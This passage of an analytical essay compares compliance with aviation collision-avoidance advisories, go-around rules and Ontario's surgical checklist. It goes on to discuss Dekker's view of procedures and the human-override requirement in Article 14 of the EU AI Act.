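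A narrower rule could also be safer, because go-arounds carry their own risks. About one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. In the example of 10,000 approaches, full compliance would add 388 go-arounds, and about 39 of them would have such an outcome at the reported rate. That estimate is probably too high, since crews are more likely to report a go-around that went badly, but an airline should still avoid requiring go-arounds that do little good.

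Blajev and Curtis expect the most from equipment that alerts the crew to an unstable approach. Pilots would no longer have to judge stability themselves, and a junior pilot could point to the alert instead of challenging the captain's judgement. Ground-proximity warnings already work this way, and they consider pilots' responses to these warnings quick and predictable. Blajev and Curtis do not measure how much an unstable-approach alert would raise compliance with the go-around rule. But their reasoning suggests that the rule on RAs has an advantage, because TCAS tells both pilots when to act and what to do.

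### A checklist that hospitals had to report using

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In a trial in eight hospitals, published in 2009, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after the hospitals introduced the checklist, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world soon adopted it.

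Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared results at 101 hospitals for three months before each one introduced its checklist and three months afterwards. The comparison covered more than 200,000 procedures:

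| Outcome, adjusted for differences between patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications within 30 days | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the measured fall in deaths was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths over the 106,370 procedures in the second period. But the study was large enough for its results to make an effect as large as the one in 2009 very unlikely.

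Ontario's hospitals reported checklist compliance of at least 98% after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, questioned whether surgical teams had really used the checklist. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, though staff may have been less likely to complete it for patients already at higher risk.

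In HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, David Urbach also suggests that compulsion itself might have been the problem, because a checklist can change a hospital's culture if the staff develop it themselves but may not if the government imposes it. The Ontario data give this idea little support. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than the others, although this is a weak test because more than a third of the hospitals started in the same month. Also, 97 of the 101 hospitals had used an educational programme or some other special effort to introduce the checklist.

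The 2009 trial may have overstated the benefit, since it had no control group and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew that researchers were watching. Incomplete use of the checklist cannot fully explain Ontario's result. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, patients in the 2009 trial did better even though staff did not complete every item. This started a debate about whether the checklist or the accompanying change in culture had helped them.

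The dispute is hard to settle because nobody independently recorded what happened in Ontario's operating theatres. Airlines have better evidence about RAs. In the pilot survey, crews reported not following about 11% of RAs, but radar showed that nearly half of responses fell short. With an independent record like radar, Ontario's ministry could have determined whether the checklist did not work or staff did not use it properly.

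### Why compliance differs so much

| | RA | Unstable approach | Ontario's checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to act | A spoken command | The crew's own comparison of the aircraft with several limits | Every operation |
| Cost of complying | Usually a short change of height | Another approach, with delay and extra fuel | A pause in the work |
| Usual result of not complying | No collision | A normal landing | No harm to the patient |
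| Evidence of compliance | Radar and flight recorders; pilots' accounts | Mainly flight recorders | Hospitals' own counts |
| Reported compliance | About 55% by radar; about 89% by pilots' accounts | About 3% | At least 98% |

The figures for pilots are not directly comparable because the radar study counted an RA as followed only if the aircraft reached the right vertical speed in time, whereas a crew complies with the go-around rule by going around. If both figures counted only the decision to comply, the gap between the two rules would be even wider.

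The difference in signals is a likely cause of that gap. An RA comes at a definite moment and specifies a manoeuvre, whereas an unstable approach can develop gradually, and the crew can always hope to correct it in the next few seconds. Practice does not explain the gap, because a short-haul pilot goes around once or twice a year but gets an RA only about once in eight years.

Crews are probably also less likely to comply when doing so disrupts the flight. Most RAs let the flight continue much as planned, but some require the crew to abandon a landing. Londner and Moss found that on parallel approaches, American crews followed only 7% of a group of RAs that almost all required this. That is close to the compliance rate for unstable approaches, even though the crews had received a spoken command. Many of them may also have had the other aircraft in sight, so disruption is unlikely to be the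 only reason.

### Commands or resources for judgement

So far the comparison has treated departures from procedure as failures. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) contrasts that view, which treats applying a procedure as rote rule-following, with one that treats it as skilled mental work in which people have to judge how the procedure fits the situation. Dekker describes a double bind in which people can fail to adapt a procedure when they need to, or adapt it and get it wrong.

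Both happened over Überlingen, where, with hindsight, the Boeing's captain should have departed from the RA and the Tupolev's crew should have followed theirs.

Dekker's *Employees* extends the argument to how organisations manage safety. They tend to treat staff as a problem to control through procedures and sanctions, and to measure safety by the absence of bad events. Dekker would rather they treated staff as a source of solutions and designed systems to suit them.

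The rule works better as a command for a pilot who has just heard a resolution advisory (RA), because the crew has only about five seconds to respond, and even a skilful improvised manoeuvre can cancel the separation that the other crew is creating.

An unstable approach leaves pilots more room for judgement than an RA does. At a normal 700 ft per minute, an aircraft takes about 86 seconds to descend from 1,000 ft. The pilots can talk to each other, and another crew's manoeuvre doesn't usually depend on their choice. It therefore seems reasonable to let them adjust a limit they have discussed beforehand, but not an RA.

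Dekker's approach is more useful for the people who write the RA rule and design the equipment. When pilots misread "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", for example, the designers changed the command instead of only telling crews to be more careful. Similarly, regulators write exceptions into the rule, such as that a stall warning outranks an RA, so that pilots don't have to make that judgement in seconds.

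*Does accepting that there is a gap between “work-as-imagined” vs “work-as-done”*, from the Norwegian industry body Norsk Industri, acknowledges that real work differs from the written procedure but denies that this excuses breaking the rules. It says workers should follow them "and if you can't, then speak up". A pilot cannot debate a resolution advisory (RA) when it sounds, but can report afterwards why it was hard to follow.

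### A law that protects the power to disregard a machine

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the text adopted in 2024. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on the companies that provide AI systems, arguing that this does not adequately address bias caused by a system's design or the setting in which people use it.

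Article 14 and the RA rule are compatible in principle. Article 14 requires that people be able to reject an output but does not specify when they should. Pilots can also physically refuse an RA, even when the autopilot is flying it, and ICAO's rule limits when they may do so. However, Article 14's clause on automation bias guards against trusting a machine too readily, while the RA rule mainly guards against pilots trusting their own eyes or a controller over the RA.

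Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The regulation also amends EU aviation law so that the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. If a future collision-avoidance system counted as such a component, the Commission would have to consider Article 14's requirement that people be able to override it, but the regulation does not oblige the Commission to adopt that requirement unchanged.
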